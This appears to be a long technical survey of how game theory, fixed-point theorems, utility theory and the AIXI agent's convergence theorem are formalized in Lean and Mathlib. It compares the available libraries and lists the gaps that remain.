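`N` is the type of players, `S i` is the type of player `i`'s strategies, and `u σ i` is player `i`'s payoff under the profile `σ`. `Function.update σ i s` is `σ` with player `i`'s strategy replaced by `s`. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their own payoff by changing only their own strategy.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Row wins if the choices match, and Column wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. In every profile the loser would gain by switching, so no profile is an equilibrium. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and the players randomize independently. If both play heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing, because each would still win half the time. Mixed strategies are the strategies of a second `Game` in which `u` is the expected payoff, so the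 same definition of equilibrium applies.

Correlated equilibrium drops the requirement that players randomize independently. A mediator draws a profile from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring the advice while the others follow it. In matching pennies, let the mediator draw heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads with probabilities `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, with Row's choice first. When Row is told "heads", following the advice wins if Column plays heads and ignoring it wins if Column plays tails, so `a ≥ b`. The same reasoning for the other three pieces of advice gives `b ≥ c`, `c ≥ d` and `d ≥ a`. All four probabilities are therefore 1/4, so the only correlated equilibrium of this game is its mixed Nash equilibrium.

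Other games have more correlated equilibria. If both players get 1 when their choices match, a mediator can flip one coin and tell both players the result. If both follow the coin, their choices always match and neither gains by deviating. No pair of independent mixed strategies produces this distribution.

### Nash's existence proof

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof uses a map that shifts each player's probabilities towards strategies that would do better. For each player and strategy `s`, let `p(s)` be the current probability of `s`. Let `g(s)` be what the player would gain by switching to `s`, or 0 if switching does not help. The new probability of `s` is

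```
(p(s) + g(s)) / (1 + G)
```

where `G` is the sum of that player's gains.

Suppose that in matching pennies Row plays heads with probability 0.5 and Column with probability 0.8. Row wins with probability 0.5 but would win with probability 0.8 by always playing heads, a gain of 0.3. The map raises Row's probability of heads to `0.8/1.3`, about 0.62. Column wins half the time with either choice, so the map leaves Column's strategy unchanged.

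A profile that the map leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. For such a profile, the formula gives `p(s) · G = g(s)` for every strategy `s`. A player's current payoff is an average over the strategies in use, so at least one of them does no better than that average. That strategy has gain 0 and positive probability, so `G` must be 0, and the player cannot gain by switching to any strategy.

The last step is to show that the map leaves some profile unchanged. This follows from Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous map from a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. Banach's theorem, which provides the fixed point for Markov decision processes, is not enough here because it applies only to contractions, and a contraction has only one fixed point. In the game where both players want to match, both playing heads and both playing tails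 are equilibria, so Nash's map has at least two fixed points.

Nash had published a different proof in 1950, using Kakutani's theorem. The theorem concerns maps that send each point to a set of points. Under suitable conditions, some point belongs to the set it is sent to. If the map sends each strategy profile to the set of all combinations of best responses to it, such a point is an equilibrium.

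### How a missing fixed-point theorem held up game theory in Mathlib

In April 2023, Tan (2023) asked in *Brouwer's fixed point theorem* whether Mathlib had a proof of the theorem. A Lean proof already existed outside the library, but it used an older version of Lean. The following year, metakuntyyy (2024) proposed in *Brouwer's theorem* that that proof be ported to the current version for use in game theory. The usual topological proof computes the homology groups of spheres, which requires a lot of algebraic machinery.

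No proof of Nash's theorem can avoid Brouwer's theorem, because Brouwer's also follows from Nash's, as one participant pointed out in *Basics of game theory?*, a discussion opened by Cīrulis (2024). Linear programming is enough for two-player zero-sum games, but not for games in general. Alexander Heckett, a game theory researcher, wrote in the same discussion that he was reluctant to formalize his own work until the foundational results had a settled form.

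A second obstacle is agreeing on definitions. In the same discussion, Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, said that applied mathematics was welcome in Mathlib but that contributors had struggled to do so. Daniel Weber offered a general definition in which agents observe a state and act on it repeatedly, but conceded that it was unusable in practice. Shreyas Srinivas expected that any definition covering every kind of game would be obscure and would make each proof harder.

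As of June 2026, Mathlib had no game-theory module. Morrison's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*, a challenge on Lean's website, reported that searches of the library for "Nash", "mixed strategy" and "best response" had found nothing relevant. Morrison's *Schauder fixed-point theorem*, another challenge on the site, described Brouwer's theorem as an open proposal and Sperner's lemma, which can be used to prove it combinatorially, as partly in Mathlib. Lean's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* listed Kakutani's theorem as absent too.

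The evidence for later months is indirect. A September release of one game-theory package takes its fixed-point theorems from outside Mathlib, and another package, updated on 20 November, contains its own proof of Brouwer's theorem. This is only weak evidence that Mathlib still lacked the theorem, because neither package would have had to change immediately if it had been added. Strategic games in Mathlib probably still fall under the first section's grade of "no definition".

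According to Morrison's page on Nash's theorem, no formalization of it was found in any major proof assistant either, but this was out of date. The page lists AI-written solutions from 25 May 2026 onwards, whereas a Lean proof had been public since September 2025, when Morrison (2025) opened a discussion of its announcement in *Nash equilibrium in finite games (Using Brouwer fixed point)*. An Isabelle proof followed on 7 May 2026 in Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL*. A 2017 development in Coq and Isabelle had also proved an equilibrium theorem, but only for a class of games derived from games that one side wins and the other loses.

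### From coloured grids to an equilibrium

The Lean proof from 2025 avoids homology. Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, describe its 4,768 lines, which start from a theorem about finite sets due to Herbert Scarf. They first prove Brouwer's theorem for a simplex, the set of probability vectors with a given number of entries. For a continuous map `f`, the proof goes as follows:

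1. Take the grid of vectors whose entries are multiples of `1/l`. Colour each grid point with the number of an entry that `f` does not decrease. There is always one, because the entries add up to 1 both before and after.
2. Scarf's theorem provides a small cluster of grid points, called a room, whose points all have different colours. Every entry whose number is not among these colours is close to 0 throughout the room.
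3. Make the grid finer and finer. By compactness, some sequence of these rooms, all with the same colours, shrinks to a single point `z`.
4. In the limit, `f` does not decrease any entry of `z` whose number is among the colours, and the other entries of `z` are 0. The coloured entries already add up to 1, so `f` cannot increase any of them either, and `f(z) = z`.

With three entries and a grid spacing of 1/800, the entries of two points in the same room differ by less than 0.01.

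If the vectors have only two entries, the simplex is a line segment and the grid is a row of points. Unless an end of the segment is a fixed point, the two ends have different colours, so some pair of neighbours in the row does too. In higher dimensions, one can walk from room to room through "doors". For a fixed missing colour, exactly one door leads in from outside, and a room that lacks only that colour has two doors, so the walk can continue. The walk never returns to a room, and there are finitely many rooms, so it must end in a room with all its colours. The Lean proof counts doors instead of following the walk, which also shows that the number of such rooms is odd.

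A mixed profile is a point in a product of simplices, one per player. Lyu and Li place the product inside a single larger simplex by putting the players' probabilities side by side and rescaling them. In matching pennies, the strategies (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.4, 0.1). Rescaling each player's block to add up to 1 recovers the original profile. This fails if a whole block is 0, so they first move such points slightly towards the centre of the simplex.

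Ramos and colleagues could skip all of this in Isabelle because its analysis library has Brouwer's theorem for compact convex sets in general. A product of simplices is such a set, so they only had to define Nash's map and check its properties.

### Libraries with different definitions of a game

Several Lean packages now cover much more than Nash's theorem. The broadest is GameTheory, which the GitHub user elazarg maintains. According to Reservoir's *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, the package's June 2026 version proved that every finite game has a mixed Nash equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. It also covered games in extensive form, which are trees of moves in which players may not know their exact position.

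Kuhn's theorem for these games is relevant to agents that act over many steps. A player can choose a complete plan at random before the game, or choose at random at each step, as the policy kernels in the section on Markov kernels do. By the theorem, both methods give the same distributions of outcomes if players remember what they have seen and done. To turn a random plan into step-by-step choices, the library uses a weaker assumption about players' memory than textbooks usually do.

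The June version also had a folk theorem for repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Players who care enough about future rounds can sustain payoffs near 3 each, because either player can punish a defection by defecting later. The theorem covers every achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to.

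*EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for the economics of computation with over 40,000 lines and 1,300 theorems. The library covers auctions, voting, matching markets, fair division and several fixed-point theorems. Ma had previously mentored a student project to prove Brouwer's theorem by Scarf's method. A separate library by Nikhil Garg (2026), organized around individual research papers, was also called *EconCSLib*, but its repository is now called AppliedModelingLib.

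Villalobos's *Discrete Game Theory* departs further from standard game theory. Its games record only which action a player prefers in each situation, not by how much, and a mixed strategy is a non-empty set of actions with no probabilities attached. One set dominates another only if every action in the first beats every action in the second against everything the opponents might still play. A program starts with all actions and removes dominated ones until no dominated actions remain. The result is an equilibrium in Villalobos's sense, and Lean can run the program.

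In matching pennies, the program removes nothing. If Row's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 3, the Nash equilibrium changes, and Column must play heads with probability 1/4 to keep Row indifferent. Villalobos's equilibrium stays the same because the order of Row's preferences hasn't changed. His existence theorem therefore cannot replace Nash's in a proof that uses the probabilities.

These libraries do not share a definition of a game:

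| Library | A game contains | Mixed strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Li | Finite strategy sets and payoffs | Real vectors with entries that add up to 1 |
| Bei and colleagues | Strategies and payoffs of any type, with conditions added theorem by theorem | Defined on top of the basic game |
| GameTheory, June 2026 | Strategies, random outcomes and utilities | `PMF`, Mathlib's discrete distributions |
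| Villalobos | Each player's ranking of actions | Non-empty sets of actions |
| Ramos and colleagues, in Isabelle | Payoffs, with one finite type of strategies for all players | Real vectors |

A formalizer can move a theorem about finite games between the first three libraries with some work. This means translating the game and its profiles, then proving that both definitions give the same expected payoffs and therefore the same equilibria. The mathematics is easy, but the proof requires converting between real numbers and the weights of a `PMF`, which belong to the non-negative reals with infinity added. Fixed-point theorems are easier to share because they do not involve games.

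A Lean version of the Isabelle theorem would also need an argument for players with different numbers of strategies. One can duplicate an existing strategy for any player who has too few, then add up the duplicates' probabilities in the equilibrium.

In infinite games, whether a profile is an equilibrium can depend on how a library defines expected payoffs. According to its November description, GameTheory, Reservoir's *Game Theory in Lean4*, assigns the value infinity to a strategy with infinite expected gains. A library that computed payoffs with Mathlib's Bochner integral would assign the same strategy the value 0.

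Definitions change within a library too. GameTheory replaced its core after tagging the old version on 13 August 2026, and provides a map from the old functions to the new ones. Reservoir (2026) lists GameTheory's latest release, from September, for Lean 4.33.1, while Reservoir's *Game Theory Formalization in Lean* gives 4.35 for Lyu and Li's package. GameTheory's documentation also compares the library with another, MathEconLib, in coverage and in what the definitions mean. The packages' lists of theorems need careful reading as well. In June, GameTheory's entry for Arrow's impossibility theorem was only the easy direction, that a dictatorship satisfies Arrow's conditions, while EconCSLib has the theorem itself.

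### How hard equilibria are to find

An agent that intends to play an equilibrium has to find one. The walk through rooms and doors can do this, but it may pass through an enormous number of rooms. The complexity class PPAD consists of search problems that this kind of walk can solve, where one end of a path in a huge graph is given and the task is to find another end. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

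An optional part of GameTheory builds on Complexitylib and CSLib to cover search problems. It proves that finding an exact mixed equilibrium of a two-player game with integer payoffs is PPAD-complete. It also connects the solutions to GameTheory's own definition of equilibrium, so the completeness result and the library's existence theorem use the same notion.

An equilibrium always exists, so deciding whether there is one is trivial. The same package also includes a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which both players have an expected payoff of at least 1, even for symmetric two-player games.

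### Players who read each other's programs

In the section on provability logic, FairBot chose its action after reading its opponent's program. To ask whether submitting FairBot is a good choice, one needs a game in which the strategies are programs. The definition of `Game` above already allows this:

```lean
def Game.programGame {N : Type} (G : Game N) (P : N → Type)
    (run : ((i : N) → P i) → (i : N) → G.S i) : Game N where
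  S := P
  u := fun π => G.u (run π)
```

`P i` is the type of programs that player `i` may submit. `run` takes everyone's programs and returns the resulting actions, and the payoffs are those of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the `mirror` program from the section on computability form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 3, and if one of them submits anything else, the other's `mirror` defects and the player who switched gets at most 1.

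Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use this definition for programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length. They specify the proof system and check the outcomes in Lean. Critch and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, had asked what happens when a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, and one of the 2026 results answers this. Where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, the Lean theorem states an answer as an assumption.

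Neither GameTheory nor EconCSLib lists program games, but `programGame` suggests that an adapter would be short. The difficult part is `run`, which must return an action for every combination of programs, while Mathlib's `Code` includes programs that never halt. Duclaux and colleagues assume a set of programs that all halt against one another.

They also assume that the set of programs is finite, so Nash's theorem gives a mixed program equilibrium. With infinitely many programs, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players each submit a program that prints a natural number, and the larger number wins. Against any mixed strategy, a large enough number wins with probability above 0.9. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability above 0.9, which is impossible.

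### Infinitely many types and players who learn

In a Bayesian game, each player has a type, which is private information such as a valuation or a goal. A shared prior distribution gives the probability of each combination of types, and a strategy assigns an action to each type. GameTheory uses `PMF`s. These are enough when the types are programs, because there are only countably many programs, but not when a type is a real number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

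According to the November description, the library's core excludes general games on measurable spaces and probability distributions on the outcomes of infinite play. A separate directory contains some experiments with infinite play. Mathlib's kernels could supply the definitions, but a proof that equilibria exist would also need a fixed-point theorem. Such a proof usually assumes compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, and uses a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces. The existence proof for reflective oracles also needs an infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem, because an oracle answers infinitely many questions. The fixed-point package that GameTheory imports covers Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems, but neither the package's nor the library's list of results includes the infinite-dimensional version.

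Manthe (2025), in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*, formalizes a major theorem about infinite play, but for a different kind of game. Two players alternate moves forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a fixed set. The theorem states that one of the players has a winning strategy if the set is Borel, which roughly means that it can be built from simple conditions in countably many steps. The games have no probabilities, and the only payoffs are winning and losing. Jäckle (2024), in *Combinatorial and positional game theory in Lean*, noted that this work was closely related to his own package on board games and suggested uniting the two.

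Formalizing players who learn about one another takes several of these pieces at once. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, each with a prior over the programs the other might be running. Mathlib has the three things needed to prove that their predictions become accurate: the measure on infinite histories that the two policies produce, each player's posterior, and a martingale convergence theorem. GameTheory has repeated games and their equilibria, but it uses discrete distributions, so someone would have to prove that its payoffs agree with averages under Mathlib's measure.

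GameTheory's June version also included Aumann's agreement theorem, the result that agents with a common prior cannot agree to disagree. The simplest version is nearly immediate because the agents have the same information. A fuller version covers agents with different information when certain facts are common knowledge. Both versions describe beliefs at one moment and do not show how agents reach agreement by watching each other act.

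### The utility theorem and a faulty axiom

Payoffs in these games are numbers that players average over chance events. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which an agent's preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) can be represented this way. If the preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utility scale can be set so that the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has 0. If the agent is then indifferent between a holiday and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the holiday has utility 0.7.

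*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a Lean proof for finitely many outcomes. Two of the axioms are that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences are transitive. Independence requires that if `p` is better than `q`, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion keeps that order. The paper's continuity axiom applies when `p` is at least as good as `q`, `q` is at least as good as `r`, and `p` is strictly better than `r`. It requires some mixture of `p` and `r` to be strictly better than `q`, and another to be strictly worse.

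As printed, both in words and in Lean, these axioms hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries, and for that agent any constant utility function will do. Suppose instead that an agent prefers a car to a bicycle, and let `p` and `q` both be the car and `r` the bicycle. Continuity then requires a lottery between the car and the bicycle that is strictly better than the car, but independence implies that every such lottery is worse than the car. The usual continuity axiom avoids this problem because it applies only when `p` is strictly better than `q` and `q` is strictly better than `r`. Li's proof would need rechecking under this weaker assumption.

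The paper also claims to matter for AI alignment, arguing that axioms in Lean can become executable code for systems that provably choose rationally. Even with the axiom repaired, the theorem would show only that an agent with consistent preferences has a utility function, not that a particular AI system has consistent preferences or that its utility function favours anything people want. Lean also cannot execute the central definitions as they stand, because they use real numbers and a noncomputable test for equality.

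## A theorem about AIXI that needs several libraries at once

AIXI, the agent that weights all computable environments by their simplicity, draws on most of the theories covered so far. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His 2012 overview, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits its ingredients to Ockham, Epicurus, Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Bellman. Stating a theorem about AIXI in Lean requires combining programs, complexities, posterior weights and expected rewards, which currently come from different libraries.

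### How AIXI predicts and acts

At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment gives the probability of each percept after any history and action. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it gives every environment `ν` in a large class a positive weight `w(ν)` and predicts with the weighted average, the mixture `ξ`:

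```
ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)
```

Here `ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)` is the probability that `ν` produces these percepts if the agent takes these actions. After observing the percepts, the agent computes the posterior weight of each `ν` by multiplying its prior weight by this probability and dividing by the mixture's probability for the same percepts.

The value of a policy in an environment after a given history is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the total remaining discount to keep it between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines AIXI as a policy that maximizes value in `ξ` when the class contains all lower semicomputable environments and `w(ν)` is proportional to `2^(−K(ν))`. Several agents can satisfy this definition, because it depends on the choice of universal machine and several actions can tie for best.

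AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable, but the agent itself is not, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. Lean users can still define the agent and reason about it, because Lean allows functions that no program computes.

### Why the value estimates converge

Fix any policy, and suppose the true environment `μ` belongs to the class. The theorem states that, along the history the policy generates in `μ`, the difference between its value in `ξ` and its value in `μ` tends to 0 with probability 1. Leike proves it in three steps:

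1. **Dominance.** The mixture includes `μ` with weight `w(μ)`, so it gives every event at least `w(μ)` times the event's true probability. The policy's own choices do not affect this, because they have the same probabilities in both cases.
2. **Merging.** Dominance implies that any event with probability 0 under the mixture has true probability 0, a condition called absolute continuity. By a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, the two conditional distributions over the entire future then merge. That is, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event tends to 0.
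3. **Value.** A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. Two distributions that differ by at most `d` on every event give averages that differ by at most `d`, so the two values converge too.

For example, suppose the class contains two coins, which land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.9 and have equal prior weight. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0. Before any tosses, the estimated value is 0.7. If the first three tosses are heads, which has probability 0.125 with the first coin and 0.729 with the second, the second coin's posterior weight is `0.729/0.854`, or about 0.85, and the estimate rises to 0.84. After 18 heads in 20 tosses, the second coin's weight exceeds 0.999 and the estimate is within 0.001 of 0.9.

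The theorem does not imply that the agent finds the best policy. Suppose the agent can also pass, which always gives a reward of 0.8 and reveals nothing about the coin. If the discount factor is below 1/2, the policy that is optimal under the mixture always passes. A toss would give 0.1 less than passing on average, and the information from it could add at most 0.1 to each later reward, which totals less than 0.1 after discounting. The agent's estimate for passing is exactly right at every step, but it never discovers that the coin would give 0.9.

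The theorem also requires the true environment to be in the class. An environment that contains a second AIXI generally isn't in it, because the second agent's actions are not computable.

### The statement for a countable class

The theorem is easiest to state for countably many environments, all of which produce a percept at every step with probability 1. For a fixed policy, each environment gives a probability measure on infinite histories, by the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. In Lean:

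```lean
import Mathlib
open MeasureTheory Filter Topology

theorem estimates_converge {S : Type} [MeasurableSpace S]
    (P : ℕ → Measure (ℕ → S)) [∀ i, IsProbabilityMeasure (P i)]
    (w : ℕ → ENNReal) (hw : ∑' i, w i = 1)
    (ξ : Measure (ℕ → S)) (hξ : ξ = Measure.sum fun i => w i • P i)
    (R : ℕ → (ℕ → S) → ℝ) (hm : ∀ t, Measurable (R t))
    (hR : ∀ t h, 0 ≤ R t h ∧ R t h ≤ 1)
    (k : ℕ) (hk : w k ≠ 0) :
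    ∀ᵐ h ∂P k, Tendsto
      (fun t => (ξ[R t | Filtration.piLE (X := fun _ : ℕ => S) t]) h
        - ((P k)[R t | Filtration.piLE (X := fun _ : ℕ => S) t]) h)
      atTop (𝓝 0) := by
  sorry
```

`S` is the type of action-percept pairs, `P i` is the measure for environment `i`, and `ξ` is the mixture of these measures. `R t h` is the discounted reward that history `h` yields after step `t`, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. `ξ[R t | …]` is the expected value of that reward under `ξ`, given the history up to step `t`. The conclusion is that the expected values under `ξ` and the true measure `P k` converge to each other for almost every history under `P k`. Mathlib already has every notion in the statement, and only the proof is missing.

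The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not seem to have a Lean proof, but a formalizer doesn't need it here. By dominance, the true measure has a density `f` of at most `1/w(μ)` relative to the mixture. Let `fₜ` be the mixture's expected value of `f` given the history up to step `t`. It equals the history's true probability divided by its probability under the mixture. For example, it is 1.71 after three heads if the second coin is the true one. Given the history, the two values differ by at most the mixture's expected value of `|f − fₜ|`, divided by `fₜ`. Lévy's upward theorem, a martingale result in Mathlib, implies that `fₜ` converges to `f`. Applying it to the largest error `|f − fₜ|` from each step onwards shows that this expected value tends to 0. Under the true measure, `f` is positive with probability 1, so the quotient also tends to 0. This argument probably takes no more than a few hundred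 lines of Lean.

Formalizing the general theorem requires care with its assumption. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* uses "dominates" for absolute continuity, while Leike reserves it for the stronger condition in step 1. Two measures can fail both conditions even if each gives every finite history a positive probability. For example, if two coins land heads with probability 1/3 and 2/3, the event that the long-run fraction of heads is at most half has probability 1 under the first coin and 0 under the second.

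The Lean statement also leaves out how the agent computes its predictions. `ξ` averages distributions over histories, whereas AIXI averages its environments' percept probabilities, weighted by the current posterior. Connecting the two requires a proof that the policy produces the measure `ξ` when it acts in the mixture environment. The measure it produces there agrees with `ξ` on every finite history, so the two are equal by the uniqueness part of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem.

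### From probability measures to semimeasures

AIXI's class also includes environments that may stop producing percepts, and Leike proves the merging results only for probability measures. When he turns to environments, he says that he sweeps most of the measure-theoretic details "under the rug". A formalizer has to supply them. The definitions could begin like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

structure Semienvironment (A E : Type) [Fintype E] where
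  prob : List (A × E) → ENNReal
  start : prob [] ≤ 1
  step : ∀ h a, ∑ e, prob (h ++ [(a, e)]) ≤ prob h

def LowerSemicomputable {A E : Type} [Primcodable A] [Primcodable E]
    (f : List (A × E) → ENNReal) : Prop :=
  ∃ q : List (A × E) → ℕ → ℕ, Computable₂ q ∧
    ∀ h, f h = ⨆ n, (q h n : ENNReal) / 2 ^ n
```

`prob h` is the probability of the percepts in `h` given its actions. `step` allows some probability to disappear at each step. `LowerSemicomputable` means that a program can list fractions whose least upper bound is `f h`. For a probability of 1/3, the list could be 0, 0, 1/4, 2/8, 5/16 and so on.

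With these, the full theorem would look roughly as follows, where `history`, `value`, `IsMeasure` and `universal` still need definitions:

```
∀ (π : Policy A E) (μ : Semienvironment A E),
  LowerSemicomputable μ.prob → μ.IsMeasure →
  ∀ᵐ h ∂history π μ,
    Tendsto (fun t => value π universal h t - value π μ h t) atTop (𝓝 0)
```

`IsMeasure` requires the true environment to lose no probability. The main difficulty is defining `history π ν` for an environment that loses some, because `traj`, Mathlib's version of the Ionescu-Tulcea construction, accepts only probability distributions. One solution, as for Solomonoff's prior, is to add a percept meaning "stopped", which receives the missing probability, gives reward 0 and repeats forever. This turns every semienvironment into an ordinary environment. If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining weight can go to an environment that stops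 immediately. The theorem for countable classes then applies, because there are only countably many programs and so only countably many lower semicomputable environments. The proof needs no other fact about computability.

The convention affects AIXI's choices, though. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.4 for certain, while action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends the interaction. Their values are 0.4 and 0.3, so A is better. If we subtract 1 from every reward, A's value becomes −0.6 and B's becomes 0, because ending the interaction still gives 0, so B is now better. Leike's claim that rescaling rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged is therefore restricted to probability measures.

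*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes two ways to rule out stopping. The first, Solomonoff normalization, is the rescaling discussed in the section on Kolmogorov complexity. The second, the measure mixture, discards the contribution of programs that produce only finite output, leaving a measure up to a constant factor. Normalizing `ξ` never lowers the probability of a finite history, so dominance and the theorem still hold, but the normalized `ξ` is no longer lower semicomputable.

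A formalization must also choose whether to require lower semicomputability of next-percept probabilities or of whole-sequence probabilities. `traj` takes kernels, which give the probability of the next percept given the history, while AIXI's class is usually defined by the probability of a whole sequence of percepts, as in `prob`. Leike points out that if a program can approximate the next-percept probabilities from below, then a program can do the same for whole sequences, but the converse does not hold. Putting the condition on the kernels would therefore define a smaller class and a different AIXI.

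### What exists for each part

The table lists what Lean's libraries had for each part of the theorem in late 2026.

| Part | Available | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and environments | Markov kernels in Mathlib; definitions of both in Degenne and Rauber's bandit package | Environments that can stop |
| Measure on infinite histories | `traj` in Mathlib | Proof that mixing environments mixes these measures |
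| Value | Conditional expectation in Mathlib | Definition for policies with memory |
| Dominance and merging | Densities and martingale convergence in Mathlib | Blackwell–Dubins theorem, or the shorter argument above |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures and their mixtures | Milovanov's package, for sequences that the agent only observes | Versions with actions |
| Complexity of an environment | Prefix complexity in Milovanov's package | A numbering of environments |
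| AIXI's policy | No definition found | Definition, and proof that a best policy exists |

The convergence theorem holds for every policy, so the last row doesn't affect it, but the row matters for anyone who wants to apply the theorem to AIXI in particular. Leike cites a proof that each environment has a deterministic optimal policy when there are finitely many actions and percepts, the rewards are bounded and the discount has a finite sum.

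Milovanov's package contains a result on the single-hypothesis learner that is related to the merging theorem. On Reservoir, this result is stated for random sequences. Papers on AIXI usually state such results "with probability 1" instead. That version follows because the set of non-random sequences has probability 0. In the other direction, *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) characterizes two notions of randomness by the merging of opinions.

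Weak merging, in which only forecasts of the next few percepts have to converge, is sometimes enough for value estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 44 steps ahead carry less than 1% of the total weight. If the reward at step `t` has weight `1/t²` instead, an agent at step 1,000 has to look about 99,000 steps ahead for the same accuracy, and that distance keeps growing. The argument for weak merging works only if the distance is bounded. The discount therefore determines whether a formalizer can use the next-symbol prediction theorems in Milovanov's package or needs merging over the entire future.

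### Where the libraries do not fit together

The prior can be a `PMF`, but infinite histories require a `Measure`. A semimeasure on finite strings is neither until the formalizer adds the stopped outcome. If one hypothesis is a Markov decision process from MDPLib, the formalizer also has to convert its finite distributions to kernels. The mixture over infinite histories needs an operation on measures, such as `Measure.sum`, because `PMF.bind` averages discrete distributions and returns another discrete distribution.

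Actions are a more serious obstacle to reusing work on Solomonoff induction. An environment only responds to actions, and Leike stresses that it is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. A universal prior over one string of alternating actions and percepts would also predict the agent's actions, and observing an action would change the weights of the hypotheses. The semimeasures therefore need actions as a separate input, and someone has to reprove the lemmas on listing and mixing semimeasures.

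Mathlib's `Computable` applies only to functions between types whose elements are encoded as natural numbers, which excludes the real numbers. A claim that a probability is computable must therefore be about rational numbers that approximate it, as in `LowerSemicomputable`. Two packages can define this differently, for example with rationals that increase towards the probability or with rationals that come within `2^(−n)` of it. These definitions are not equivalent, because only the second guarantees the accuracy of each approximation.

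Unlike the theorem about value estimates, some variants of AIXI involve a formal proof system. Hutter's time-limited agent, AIXItl, searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its own future reward. Verifying claims about that search could require both a theory of programs and a theory of arithmetic. A formalizer would have to prove that one of Foundation's theories of arithmetic meets the assumptions of Milovanov's abstract incompleteness results, and translate between Milovanov's bit strings and Foundation's number codes.

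The packages also have to use the same version of Mathlib. Milovanov's package used 4.31.0 in June 2026, according to Reservoir, and 4.35.0 by November. *debate*, a Lean package for AI debate, still required Mathlib 4.8.0 in a September 2025 copy of its page. Combining the two would require updating *debate* across 27 versions of Lean, which may be less work than it sounds if *debate* uses little of Mathlib.

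### Formalizations of agent and alignment theory

Searches for AIXI in Lean in late 2026 found nothing closer than Milovanov's package. A search for logical induction returned only general logic libraries. None of the packages described earlier lists reflective oracles, although a smaller project could exist.

Lean does have proofs of several other theoretical results about agents and AI safety. One of these, which Geoffrey Irving announced in November 2023, is about debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks a winner. If the judge is modelled as a polynomial-time program, optimal debaters can convince it of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, but finding their arguments may take unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a protocol in which an honest debater needs far less computing power. The *Stochastic doubly-efficient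 debate formalization* proves in Lean that the main version of this protocol is correct when the debaters and judge can consult random oracles.

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The package has its own type for random computations that consult several oracles, a combination that Mathlib's computability theory lacks. This type is not enough for reflective oracles, because its computations are built from Lean functions rather than program codes, so an oracle cannot take one as input and answer questions about it.

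In another project, *Outcome indistinguishability*, Irving (2025) formalized a learning algorithm by Dwork and colleagues. Given a set of tests for telling predicted outcomes from real ones, the algorithm finds a predictor that no test can distinguish from reality by more than `ε`. The predictor is a circuit, and the Lean theorem bounds its size by a constant times `|Y| log|Y| / ε²`, where `|Y|` is the number of possible outcomes. Here too, the package defines its own model of computation, in which circuits operate on real numbers.

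Aumann's agreement theorem also has a Lean proof outside the GameTheory library. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson reports that Scott Kominers and the startup Axiom Math formalized it. The repository for Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* separates the input and output of the company's AI prover from a final version that people cleaned up. The proofs use Lean 4.28.0 and are not guaranteed to work in other versions.

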